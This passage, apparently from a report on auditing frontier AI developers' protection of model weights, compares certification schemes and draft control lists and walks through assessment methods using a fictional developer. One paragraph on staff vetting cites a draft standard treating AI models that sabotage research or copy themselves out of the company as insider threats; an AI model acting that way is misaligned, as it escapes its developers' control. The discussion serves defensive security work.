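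Providers must also keep reporting after certification. FedRAMP used to call this "continuous monitoring", but criticised its own practice as little more than periodic scanning for flaws. Providers now report every quarter on changes, incidents and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. They must give 30 business days' notice before a change that introduces substantial new security risks.

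Providers must report some incidents within 15 minutes, but an incident is reportable only if it harms, or is likely to harm, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If a thief copied a developer's weights without endangering that data, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft under this rule.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. An organisation sets a policy for how it develops or uses AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects on people, and keeps its processes under review. It also writes a statement of applicability, and a certifier audits the result.

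Security is only one of the subjects this process has to cover, alongside matters such as data quality, human oversight and what users are told. The certifier checks how the company manages AI, not whether a particular attacker could steal its weights. A developer could run this process well and still store its weights on a poorly protected server. Other AI certificates should be read with the same care. In October 2026, for example, the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

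The following table gives the most that a reader can safely infer from each scheme, assuming the assessor did the work properly.

| Scheme | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1, unqualified | The described controls were suitably designed on one date | The controls worked in daily use |
| SOC 2 Type 2, unqualified | The described controls worked well enough over the stated period to meet the chosen criteria | Systems outside the description are secure, or nothing has changed since |
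| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working process for managing security risks inside the stated boundary | The company has any particular control, or could stop a particular attacker |
| FedRAMP | The named cloud service met the government's requirements for its class | The developer's research systems have the same protection |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working process for managing AI | The company's systems are secure |

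### A clean report that leaves out the weights

Marlow, the fictional developer from the previous section, obtains a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June. The report's scope is the "Marlow Assistant and API", and Marlow chooses the security and confidentiality categories. The system description covers the servers that process customers' requests, the database of their conversations, the support staff's tools and the company's login system. The auditor finds no exceptions and gives an unqualified opinion.

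Marlow trains its models and stores their weights, including copies saved during training, on a separate cluster that its research group runs. The system description does not mention this cluster. In May, during the period the report covers, a thief tricks a researcher into giving up a password for the cluster and copies the weights of an unreleased model.

The auditor's opinion can still be correct. A bank that used the report to decide whether to send Marlow confidential documents was relying on it properly, because the systems that hold those documents were in scope. But an official who saw "SOC 2 compliant" on Marlow's website and inferred that the weights were safe had no basis for thinking so. (Auditors don't use the word "compliance" in SOC 2 examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy.)

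The customer-facing servers also need a copy of the weights to answer questions, so one copy was in scope. The auditor's tests of who could log in to those servers would have given that copy some protection. However, a SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the company's "service commitments and system requirements" (ANS report), and Marlow's commitments are about its customers' data. Unless Marlow also made protecting the weights a requirement, the auditor may not have checked whether an engineer with a valid login could copy them.

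The report can still help an assessor who is interested in the weights. If researchers use the same login system and kind of laptop as everyone else, the auditor's evidence about those also applies to the training cluster. The assessor could check this and spend more time on what the auditor did not examine.

The data centre operator Digital Realty has a SOC 2 report for 2023 covering its "Data Center Services system". If Marlow rented space from such an operator, the operator's report might cover the doors, guards and power supply, but it would not ordinarily cover how Marlow set up its own servers. Marlow could therefore give a customer clean reports on both its product and the building even if no auditor had examined the training cluster inside.

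Marlow could include the cluster next time, since the AICPA's rules allow it. This would cost money and could lead to exceptions, and customers who mainly care about their own data may not ask for it. They would at least learn about the gap by asking the questions Mondaq recommends for any report, including what it covers, when the testing took place and what has changed since. The last question is especially important for an AI developer, which may have built another cluster after the auditor finished.

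### Where the standards fit training data centres poorly

Even with a wider scope, general standards would leave gaps, because they assume a more conventional data centre than the ones that train frontier models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared these data centres with the assumptions behind widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. It covered only sites with one owner and one tenant, and identified six main gaps.

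- **Network traffic.** Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves a data centre, and divide the internal network into separate zones. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another inside the site, where these methods are less useful.
- **Management systems.** Each server has a small controller that lets administrators manage it remotely, and other software manages the whole cluster. An attacker who takes over these systems could spread across the cluster.
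- **Hardware and suppliers.** Specialised chips, network cards and their built-in software (firmware) all have to be trustworthy. Few companies make them, so buyers have less power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each one is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards do not say enough about protecting it.
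- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle the amount of data in a training cluster. Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** A capable state might collect the signals that equipment gives off. Standards rarely recommend enough protection against this outside classified sites.

A company can already include checkpoints in its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment or write SOC 2 controls for them, but neither scheme requires this. The network gap is harder to close because, according to the foundation, some of the necessary inspection points do not exist. An assessor can record the missing equipment as a risk but cannot fail a company for not having it.

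The foundation found that developers and data centre operators must either treat these sites as traditional data centres or improvise controls, and have no consistent basis for assessing them. Two assessors could therefore agree about a developer's office network but have little common ground for judging its training cluster. For now, the foundation recommends adapting NIST's controls for high-impact systems, treating checkpoint stores as highly sensitive, isolating management networks and preparing for incidents such as weight theft. NIST is also studying the problem, and in July published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

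The foundation compared standards with the design of training clusters. This is a good way to find missing requirements, but it doesn't show how often attackers exploit the resulting gaps. The foundation describes many of the controls in general standards as foundational to ordinary data centres and company IT, and it did not conclude that those standards are wrong.

### The case for ordinary standards

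A developer can lose its most valuable assets through ordinary mistakes. In *Lock, Stock, and Two Neural Networks* (2023), the law firm ZwillGen argued that AI systems need largely the same security practices as other software, such as limiting outsiders' access, checking code and tracking risks. It kept this advice when it updated the article in 2025. It also recommended some measures specific to AI, such as protecting training data from deliberate corruption.

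ZwillGen gives no breach figures to support its argument, but the Claude Mythos breach fits it fairly well, because general standards already cover contractors' accounts and suppliers. A developer that spent its security budget on shielding against stray signals but left old contractor accounts open would have its priorities wrong.

Public cases probably leave out most advanced state operations, so they may make attacks look more ordinary than they are. The argument is still strong for amateurs and common criminals, who will usually take the easiest route, but it is weaker for an intelligence service that can wait months and pay for a more difficult one.

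Even if ordinary controls would stop most attacks, they have to be in place where the attacker gets in. A certificate for the public service gives little assurance if the weak account belongs to a researcher or supplier outside its scope. For most developers, the cheapest improvement would probably be to extend their SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to the training cluster and every store of weights, and assessors could do much of that work using existing standards. Protection against attacks by the most capable states would still need requirements written for AI systems.

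## The rival lists of controls for securing AI models, and where they disagree

Several organisations are writing security requirements specifically for AI, but none of their lists is generally accepted. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson found "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" for securing AI data centres. An assessor who wants AI-specific criteria therefore has to choose a list, and that choice can determine whether a developer passes.

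### A draft aimed at the strongest attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed list, and it covers SL5, RAND's top level of protection. Its controls are meant to stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. They published the standard in March 2026 as version 0.1, a preliminary draft, and wrote it mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. The task force wants such a company to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

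The technical side of the project involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

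The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of controls. NIST leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations". The draft fills in this blank with every entrance and exit of the "Red Zones", the rooms where people may handle protected information. A company could pass under NIST's text alone with one vestibule at the front door, but two assessors using the overlay would look for vestibules in the same places.

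The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, all concerning things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full overlay on the controls for Impact Level 6, a US Department of Defense category. A developer could therefore meet all 43 and still be well short of SL5.

The design is a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave. Researchers, and models that run experiments for them, work in the wider network and send requests to the enclave. The design is for training and internal use, so an assessor could not apply it to the servers that handle requests from a developer's customers.

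Some of the requirements go beyond what developers can currently buy or build. The draft calls for AI chips that keep data safe even when an attacker controls the host computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. The draft also requires developers to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, which nobody can yet do reliably against a skilled attacker. An assessor could confirm that a company isolates and screens incoming data, but not that the screening would catch a skilled attack.

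The draft does not include a procedure for outside assessors. It adapts US intelligence agencies' rules for secure buildings, but has the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with a government's approval.

### NIST's workshop and drafts

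NIST held an online workshop on AI data centre security on 22 and 23 July 2026. The US government's AI Action Plan had called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes the workshop as part of the agency's effort to develop them.

Speakers presented four separate efforts in one two-hour session, according to the agenda from NIST (2026): the SL5 overlay, a "RAND SL3 Standard", a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The agenda gives only talk titles for RAND's standard and CAISI's framework, so it contains nothing from either that an assessor could apply. RAND's standard could be the most useful of the four, because SL3 is much closer than SL5 to what developers now promise.

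**SP 800-239**, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is a 21-page analysis of threats with some basic recommendations. It is meant as groundwork for later guidelines and does not yet contain a list of controls. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson at CAISI, whose framework he also presented. NIST published the draft on 27 July and took comments until 25 September.

Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which already have an overlay. They divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and look for threats that a supercomputer would not face. For example, an AI data centre has to accept requests from the public, so an attacker can send many ordinary-looking requests and use the answers to train an imitation of the model. They limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the building, its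 power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

NIST is also writing a **Cyber AI Profile**, which adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework for organisations that use AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as nonbinding. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month. It then planned three working sessions to refine the text, and intended to publish the next version, an initial public draft, during 2026.

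NIST's preliminary draft profile for AI mostly describes results to achieve. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists examples such as giving AI systems their own identities and credentials, testing backups of important AI assets, and restricting the code that AI agents can run. These measures are sensible for almost any company, but a developer would still have to decide how strict each one should be.

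**NIST's AI overlays** should be more specific. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (May 2026) list an overview and four sets of controls as proposed documents. The sets cover predictive AI, generative AI, agents and the secure development of AI systems. The last is probably the most relevant to frontier developers, although they also build and run agents.

### Lists for a wider market

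Most organisations that need AI security controls do not train frontier models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, wrote its AI Controls Matrix for them. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) announced the latest version in July, a year after the first. The new version covers more and includes a section on model security.

The matrix has 18 domains, with separate guidance for different kinds of company. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the first control requires an organisation to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" policies for audits. An assessor can easily check that such policies exist and that people follow them, but a company could meet the control with either strict or lenient policies.

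The alliance also runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI, and is writing an annex to the matrix on catastrophic risks. According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), the annex will specify what evidence companies must produce and how independent assessors should test it. The alliance planned to write the controls between June and September 2026, develop ways to validate them by December, and finish at the end of 2027. If it keeps to this schedule, assessors will have the testing criteria that the SL5 draft lacks. However, the annex is mainly about people losing control of AI systems, which overlaps only partly with theft by a foreign state.

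In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that year and later into a European standard. HITRUST, an American certification organisation best known in health care, certifies the security of deployed AI systems. OWASP, a volunteer group that publishes advice on software security, lists controls for people who build and test AI applications in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). A frontier developer could use any of these, but none was written chiefly to stop an intelligence service from stealing model weights.

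Another RAND document for general use, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. It is intended as practical help, not as a replacement for compliance frameworks.

| List | Attacker assumed | What it covers | Style of wording | Way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | The most capable states | A developer's isolated network, sites, staff and suppliers | Specific controls, some with numbers | No procedure for outside assessors |
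| SP 800-239 draft | A range, from ordinary attackers to states | The computing environment of a data centre | General recommendations | None |
| Cyber AI Profile draft | A range, including attackers who use AI | An organisation that uses AI | Outcomes | None specific to AI developers |
| NIST's AI overlays (proposed) | No single class | A type of AI system, or its development | Adapted controls | Could draw on NIST's general methods for SP 800-53 |
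| AI Controls Matrix | No single class | A company's AI services, according to its role | Policies and processes | The STAR for AI programme |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No single class | An AI system throughout its life | Principles with more detailed provisions | None in the principles themselves |
| HITRUST certification | No single class | An AI system in use | Specific requirements | HITRUST's own assessment programme |
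| OWASP AISVS | No single class | An AI application | Requirements that a tester can check | Built into the wording |

The general lists come with better testing methods, while the SL5 draft describes the attacker most clearly. Anyone assessing a frontier developer needs both, and for now would have to combine the SL5 draft with the general lists.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weight files are so large that they take a long time to steal if the developer limits how fast data can leave its systems. The developer can enforce this limit in hardware, where a stolen password or a flaw in ordinary software will not remove it. The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it, which makes it attractive against attackers who are good at hiding.

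RAND puts hardware limits of this kind at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues make them the last line of defence at SL5, with a cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave. Anything over the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Guo and Tomlinson mention the idea in one sentence, which says that "some high-security AI data centers" can limit the rate at their gateways. They don't recommend a limit for every AI data centre or give a figure.

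The two NIST-style texts also put the limit in different places. A gateway at the edge of a data centre carries answers to customers, software updates and research results as well as anything a thief might send, so a limit there has to be fairly high. An enclave has much less legitimate traffic, so its limit can be lower. Guo and Tomlinson also use "rate limiting" to mean a restriction on how many requests a user can make of the model. That slows down someone trying to imitate the model from its answers but does not stop a thief copying the weight files. An assessor who sees "rate limiting" on a developer's list of controls should ask which kind it is.

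None of these authors sets a number for the limit. Thiergart and colleagues require it to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales" and list the exact thresholds among their open questions. Suppose Marlow, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has weights that take up two terabytes. The time a thief would need to copy them is their size divided by the speed of the connection.

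| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | Just under 2 days |
| 10 megabits per second | About 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 6 months |

Marlow chooses one megabit per second. Two assessors both read the requirement correctly but reach different verdicts. One passes this rate because the model will be out of date in six months. The other fails it because state intrusions often go unnoticed for years and a six-month-old model would still be valuable.

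The calculation also depends on details that neither text specifies. Guo and Tomlinson explain that chips increasingly use less precise numbers. A thief who stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the file size and the time needed to steal it, though perhaps with some loss of quality. The SL5 draft allows several enclaves at different sites. If five of them hold the same model, a thief inside all five could take a different fifth from each and finish in 37 days. An assessor should therefore add up the limits on every copy of the weights.

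Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on outgoing data also depends on the model being much larger than the data the developer needs to send out. They suggest keeping that data small by, for example, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. If a developer's models became small enough, or its outputs large enough, the limit would no longer be useful and the developer would need other controls.

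### Vetting staff

A limit on outgoing data protects less well against an employee who can change the limit or carry a drive out of the building. The papers that cover staff broadly agree that people with more access need more checking, but differ over how far an employer should go.

NIST's general catalogue requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access to a system, and to rescreen them under conditions the organisation sets. One developer could meet this requirement by calling a former employer, and another by conducting months of interviews.

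The SL5 draft specifies much of what NIST leaves open. It puts every position in one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff to the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a form modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above must also give notice of travel. Only people at the fifth level can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

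Two assessors could check most of this in the same way. They would find it harder to agree whether the vetting was good enough, because the draft leaves detailed procedures to a separate document and a company cannot see much of what a government investigator can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be adequate against a top-priority state operation, and suggest that governments may have to share information or create new legal powers. They are also unsure how to vet people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

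RAND reached a similar view of its highest levels for research secrets, where a company might have to vet staff to government standards. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security as well as secure hardware and software. Nevo also worked on RAND's 2024 report, and Thiergart and colleagues take their definition of SL5 from that report. Because these texts are closely related, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

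SP 800-239 has no requirements for vetting staff, because Guo and Tomlinson exclude personnel from its scope. They still call insiders a "critical risk", and they count AI agents as insiders because agents can act on their own. An assessor who used only this draft would have no criteria for checking how the company hired people.

Background forms and interviews don't work on AI agents, so a developer with a thousand employees and many thousands of running agents could vet every employee thoroughly and still leave most of its insiders unexamined. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem, but include no measures specifically for it in this version.

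### Training across several sites

The lists come closest to conflict over where a developer can train its models. Companies increasingly connect several data centres to train one model, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson treat this as a normal practice that carries extra risk. They describe its benefits and cite Microsoft's dedicated fibre links between sites, but warn that attackers could intercept the traffic.

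The SL5 draft would rule out most current forms of training across sites, because each weight enclave has to be in one building and the enclaves cannot connect to one another over a network. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training "may prove infeasible" under these rules. They speculate that a developer could carry updates between sites on physical drives once a day, which would need a very different training method.

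The task force is not certain that the rule is necessary. The draft allows links between other parts of the secure network if each has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. One of the three main questions on which the task force wants evidence is whether such a link could also protect the weights against a top state attacker. If it could, the conflict with current practice could largely disappear. Otherwise, developers now building connected sites may be spending billions on an arrangement that cannot reach SL5.

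### How much the authors agree

The field is less divided than the number of lists makes it look. The SL5 Task Force and NIST both build on the same general catalogue of controls, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends doing so. The foundation wants overlays to be the main route to standardisation, and sees its advice as extending work already under way at NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance. A company that already uses NIST's controls could adopt much of this work without starting again.

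The lists also share many techniques. Thiergart and colleagues, like Guo and Tomlinson, want hardware that can check its own software at start-up, protection for data while a chip is using it, and close monitoring of unusual traffic. Both groups want people to approve critical actions, but the SL5 draft requires two people for important operations on weights, while Guo and Tomlinson don't specify a number.

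Agreement is probably strongest on basic protection. RAND's experts disagreed little about SL1 and SL2, and general security standards already cover many of the same subjects. An assessor could fail a developer for letting staff keep weights on unprotected laptops with little objection from any of the authors discussed here.

Agreement in principle is easy to find but of little use to an assessor. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 statements about what leading developers should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. The statements covered safety and governance as well as security, and they described broad practices rather than details such as whether a data limit should be one megabit per second or ten. RAND later asked its experts about particular attacks and measures, and found much less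 agreement at the higher security levels.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts that research and testing could settle, such as whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a major state. Testing won't resolve the disagreement over vetting, which has more to do with how much intrusion a company should impose on its staff. Many apparent differences are gaps in coverage, because the documents were meant to cover different things. SP 800-239 doesn't reject staff vetting, and the SL5 draft doesn't reject multifactor login, but neither would give an assessor a complete set of criteria.

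The most awkward gap for assessors is in the middle of RAND's scale. General standards cover much of SL2 and the SL5 draft covers part of SL5, but developers' stated aims mostly fall between the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concedes that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, and expects that on the present path developers will automate AI research before they reach it. An assessor of a company aiming for SL3 or SL4 can work from RAND's 2024 recommendations, but RAND did not write them as a complete standard.

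### Whether to settle on a list now

Thiergart and colleagues argue that some decisions cannot wait for a perfect standard. A company has to shield a building against stray signals during construction, and chip designers need to know about security features years before the chips go on sale. If developers wait, the buildings and chips of 2029 will lack what the standard requires. An agreed list would also let developers make the same demands of chipmakers, who can easily ignore one company's request for a special feature, especially when demand for chips exceeds supply.

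A common list would also make developers easier to compare. In a report on how government might promote AI security, RAND warned that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches cast doubt on whether companies can regulate themselves. A developer that spends heavily on security has no accepted way to prove it is better protected than a rival that spends less, so customers have little reason to reward it.

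RAND also warns that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, keep small firms out of the market and weaken American companies against foreign ones. For example, a start-up could probably manage the rescreening and signed code in the SL5 draft, but not the shielded building in which two cleared people must always be present. If a government made such a list compulsory, only the few developers that can afford it might remain.

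A fixed list can also become outdated. The SL5 limit on outgoing data depends on models staying large, and the screening requirement depends on research that may not succeed. Guo and Tomlinson warn that companies often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can write security procedures for them. Companies have a reason to keep meeting a requirement written into a contract or law even after it stops being useful, and staff who maintain an old control for the auditor have less time for a new threat. The near-identical SOC 2 reports that some firms sell show how easily a familiar list can become mere paperwork.

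Some controls are much more likely to go out of date than others. Multifactor login, a complete record of where the weights are, and prompt removal of former employees' accounts will still be useful with the next generation of chips. Assessors could adopt a common minimum for these now, since waiting for agreement would gain little. Specific chip designs and methods for detecting harmful data are changing much faster, so a numbered draft with a revision date seems better for them than a permanent rule.

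In GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), NIST researchers stress practical evaluations and cooperation with industry as ways to get AI standards into use. A standard-setter can often specify a test and leave the design open, so that companies can change their methods without waiting for a new edition. NIST's general control on data theft already requires organisations to test whether someone can get information out, but lets each organisation choose how often. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a frequency either. A later version could require testers to try every three months to move a dummy file the size of the real weights out of each enclave, and set the longest time that the attempt may go unnoticed. Marlow's two assessors could still disagree about whether the standard was strict enough, but they would have the same test result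 and the same threshold for passing.

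## How assessors check that controls exist and work

An assessor who has chosen a list of requirements still has to find out whether the developer meets them. NIST's catalogue of controls has a companion guide, SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), which explains how to assess each control. NIST issued the current edition in January 2022 and a patch in November 2023.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the guide for private organisations that hold sensitive government information. The Canadian government's equivalent, *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security), uses almost the same text. The method works for any written control, although neither government wrote it for AI developers.

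### Examine, interview and test

The method breaks each requirement into "determination statements" that the assessor must confirm or reject separately. For administrators' accounts, Ross and Pillitteri ask whether the organisation has defined who may hold one, whether only those people do, and whether they use an ordinary account for work that doesn't need administrator access. A company can easily meet the first of these and fail the second because other people also hold administrators' accounts.

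Assessors can gather evidence in three ways. They can examine things such as written policies, system settings and people at work, interview the people involved, or test a control by using it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. If a rule requires two people to approve every export of model weights, an assessor could read the rule, ask an engineer how the last export went, and then have the engineer attempt an export with only one approval. A simulated attack is a more ambitious form of this testing.

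The guide also lets assessors set the depth and coverage of their work at basic, focused or comprehensive. Even comprehensive coverage requires only a "sufficiently large" sample, according to *800-53a*, a set of unofficial notes on the guide. Ross and Pillitteri likewise set no expected number of methods or items of evidence. One assessor can therefore spend an afternoon on a control and another a week, and both can still be following the guide. According to the notes, the quality of the results depends on the assessor's reasons for choosing the evidence, so a reader who wants to compare two assessments needs to see those reasons.

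### From the scope to the fixes

An assessment of Marlow, the fictional developer from earlier sections, would begin with an agreed scope. The assessor and Marlow list the systems, controls and period to be covered, then agree on the methods for assessing each control. Some controls, such as the login system, serve the whole company. If another assessor has already checked these, this one doesn't need to repeat the work, but does have to confirm that the training cluster uses the company's login system rather than its own.

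The assessor then reads Marlow's policies and network diagrams. Contradictions between documents help the assessor decide where to look next. For example, a diagram might show three stores of weights when the inventory lists two.

Assessors interview staff after reading the documents, so that they can ask about particulars. The manager who wrote a rule will usually describe how it should work, while an engineer who has to follow it may describe how people get round it. An interview is weak evidence that a control works, but it often leads to better evidence.

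The assessor next inspects settings and logs, and checks a sample of individual records. Ideally, the assessor watches an administrator produce each list of records directly from the system, since an emailed spreadsheet may be old or incomplete.

For each determination statement, the assessor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding can mean that the control fell short or, as Ross and Pillitteri allow, that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. The written explanation therefore matters more than the label. A failed control may do little harm if other controls make up for it. Marlow's management decides which of the remaining risks to accept.

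Marlow then writes a plan of action with dates for the repairs. If it changes a control before the final report, the assessor must reassess it. A good check of a repair also looks for the cause of the problem. Deleting a former employee's account fixes only that account, and the next person to leave may keep theirs too if nobody has told the IT team to expect a notice from the personnel office.

### What guidance written for AI adds

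The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) accompany the alliance's matrix of AI controls and apply to companies that train models. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that earlier independent audits covered the training environments, the data pipelines and the systems that serve customers. That check would have shown that Marlow's SOC 2 report left out the training cluster.

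The guidelines are most useful for finding everything that needs checking. Under them, auditors should obtain a full inventory of the models that a company developed or changed during the period, and compare it with training job logs, model code repositories and the systems that release models. A model that appears in the training logs but not in the inventory would otherwise go unassessed. Auditors should also verify that weights and checkpoints are digitally signed and that the company validates the signatures before using the files, which helps protect against tampering.

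Much of the rest concerns bias, documentation and harmful outputs, and the wording is often vague. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for a "representative sample" of models without specifying its size, and leaves auditors to use their professional judgement.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published interview questions for assessors in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). *SAFE-AI* identifies 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI affects. It divides an AI system into its environment, software platform, models and data, with separate questions for each part. On least privilege, the assessor asks which permissions each group has and whether any group has more than it needs, first for the servers and then for the models. Asking separately makes it harder for a developer to answer only for the servers and imply that the weights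 have the same protection.

The questions come with expected answers that contain blanks for the company to fill in. A manager could fill them in fluently and still be wrong, so the answers are best treated as claims to check. One expected answer sets a usable minimum for logs by requiring every record of access to a model to give the time, the person and the action. Kressel and colleagues wrote mainly for organisations that acquire AI models from others, and they warn that access controls do not address the risk from insiders. An assessor of a frontier developer would need to ask harder questions about staff who are authorised to access its models.

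### Designed, in place, and working all year

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when everyone follows it, and it is in place if the company has installed it. To say that it worked throughout a period, the assessor needs evidence from the whole period, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 examination. People often say that a control "works" when the assessor has established only that it is well designed or in place.

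Suppose that Marlow requires two people to approve any new access to the weights. The assessor reads the rule in July and considers it sound. The access system's settings require two approvals, so the control is in place. But the system's change log shows that an engineer switched the requirement off on 3 March to rescue a failing training run, and that it stayed off until 12 March. Eleven people gained access in those nine days. The findings about the rule and the settings are correct, but they would mislead anyone who used them to judge whether the control worked in March.

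A control can also be broken for a long time without anybody noticing. At Morgan Stanley, an American bank, limits meant to confine an employee to his own clients' records had not worked for a decade, according to *AC-6*, a page by the security vendor UpGuard. The employee took client data, parts of it appeared online, and the US securities regulator fined the bank $1 million. An assessor who read a description of the limits might well have approved them, but logging in as the employee and requesting the records of somebody else's client would have exposed the fault in minutes.

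### One claim, from start to finish

Before testing Marlow's claim that "only approved staff can read the weights", the assessor has to settle what the words mean. "The weights" should include checkpoints, backups and compressed versions. "Read" should include seeing a file's contents through a program that can open it. "Approved" should require a named approver and a reason for each person.

The assessor then asks for evidence. An old assessment sheet, AT&T's *Apx M14 Access Control High Impact* (2018), has a good basic list for checking accounts: the active user and system accounts, people who left recently, accounts that the company recently disabled, and the date of each account's last login. These lists are most useful side by side. If someone left on 1 May and their account logged in on 9 May, either the company was slow to close the account or somebody else was using it. For the weights,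 the assessor also needs the following:

- an inventory of every place that holds a copy
- the permissions on each store and on the encryption keys, straight from the system
- the approval record for each person and program with access
- logs of who opened the files between January and June
- the change history of the permissions and of the logging itself.

The assessor's main job is to look for anyone or anything that can read the files but isn't on Marlow's list of approved staff, even if all sixty people on the list should have access.

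| Other possible readers | Why a staff list misses them | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts, which programs and AI agents use | They do not belong to a person | What each account can open, and who can change the program or use its password |
| Backups | Another team often runs them, with its own permissions | Who can restore a copy, and to where |
| Cloud administrators | They may work for the cloud provider, or hold rights over the whole account | Whether they can open files, obtain keys or grant themselves access |
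| Contractors | The personnel office may not record them | Contracts and end dates, against the list of active accounts |

Service accounts belong in the test because NIST's least-privilege control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users.

The assessor finds that a contractor whose project ended in April still has an account that can open the files. A disk-usage tool's service account can also read the files' contents, though the tool needs only their sizes. The assessor asks an engineer outside the sixty to open a dummy weight file, and the system denies access. The same engineer then adds a line to the disk tool's code, and the tool copies the dummy file into a folder that the engineer can read. Seventy-five engineers without approval can edit that code.

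The assessor records Marlow's definition of who may read the weights as "satisfied". The permissions do not match that definition, because of the contractor and the disk tool, so the assessor records them as "other than satisfied". Marlow keeps its access logs for only 90 days, so the assessor cannot tell who opened the files between January and March. The assessor records this as "other than satisfied" too, for lack of evidence.

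Another competent assessor might have taken "can read" to mean direct permission to open the files, and never looked at the disk tool's code. That assessor would have found the contractor and reported one small lapse. The results would differ because the criterion's wording allows both readings. If it had prohibited anyone without approval from obtaining the contents of a weight file by any route, including by changing software that can open it, both assessors would have had to check the tool's code.

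### How many records to check

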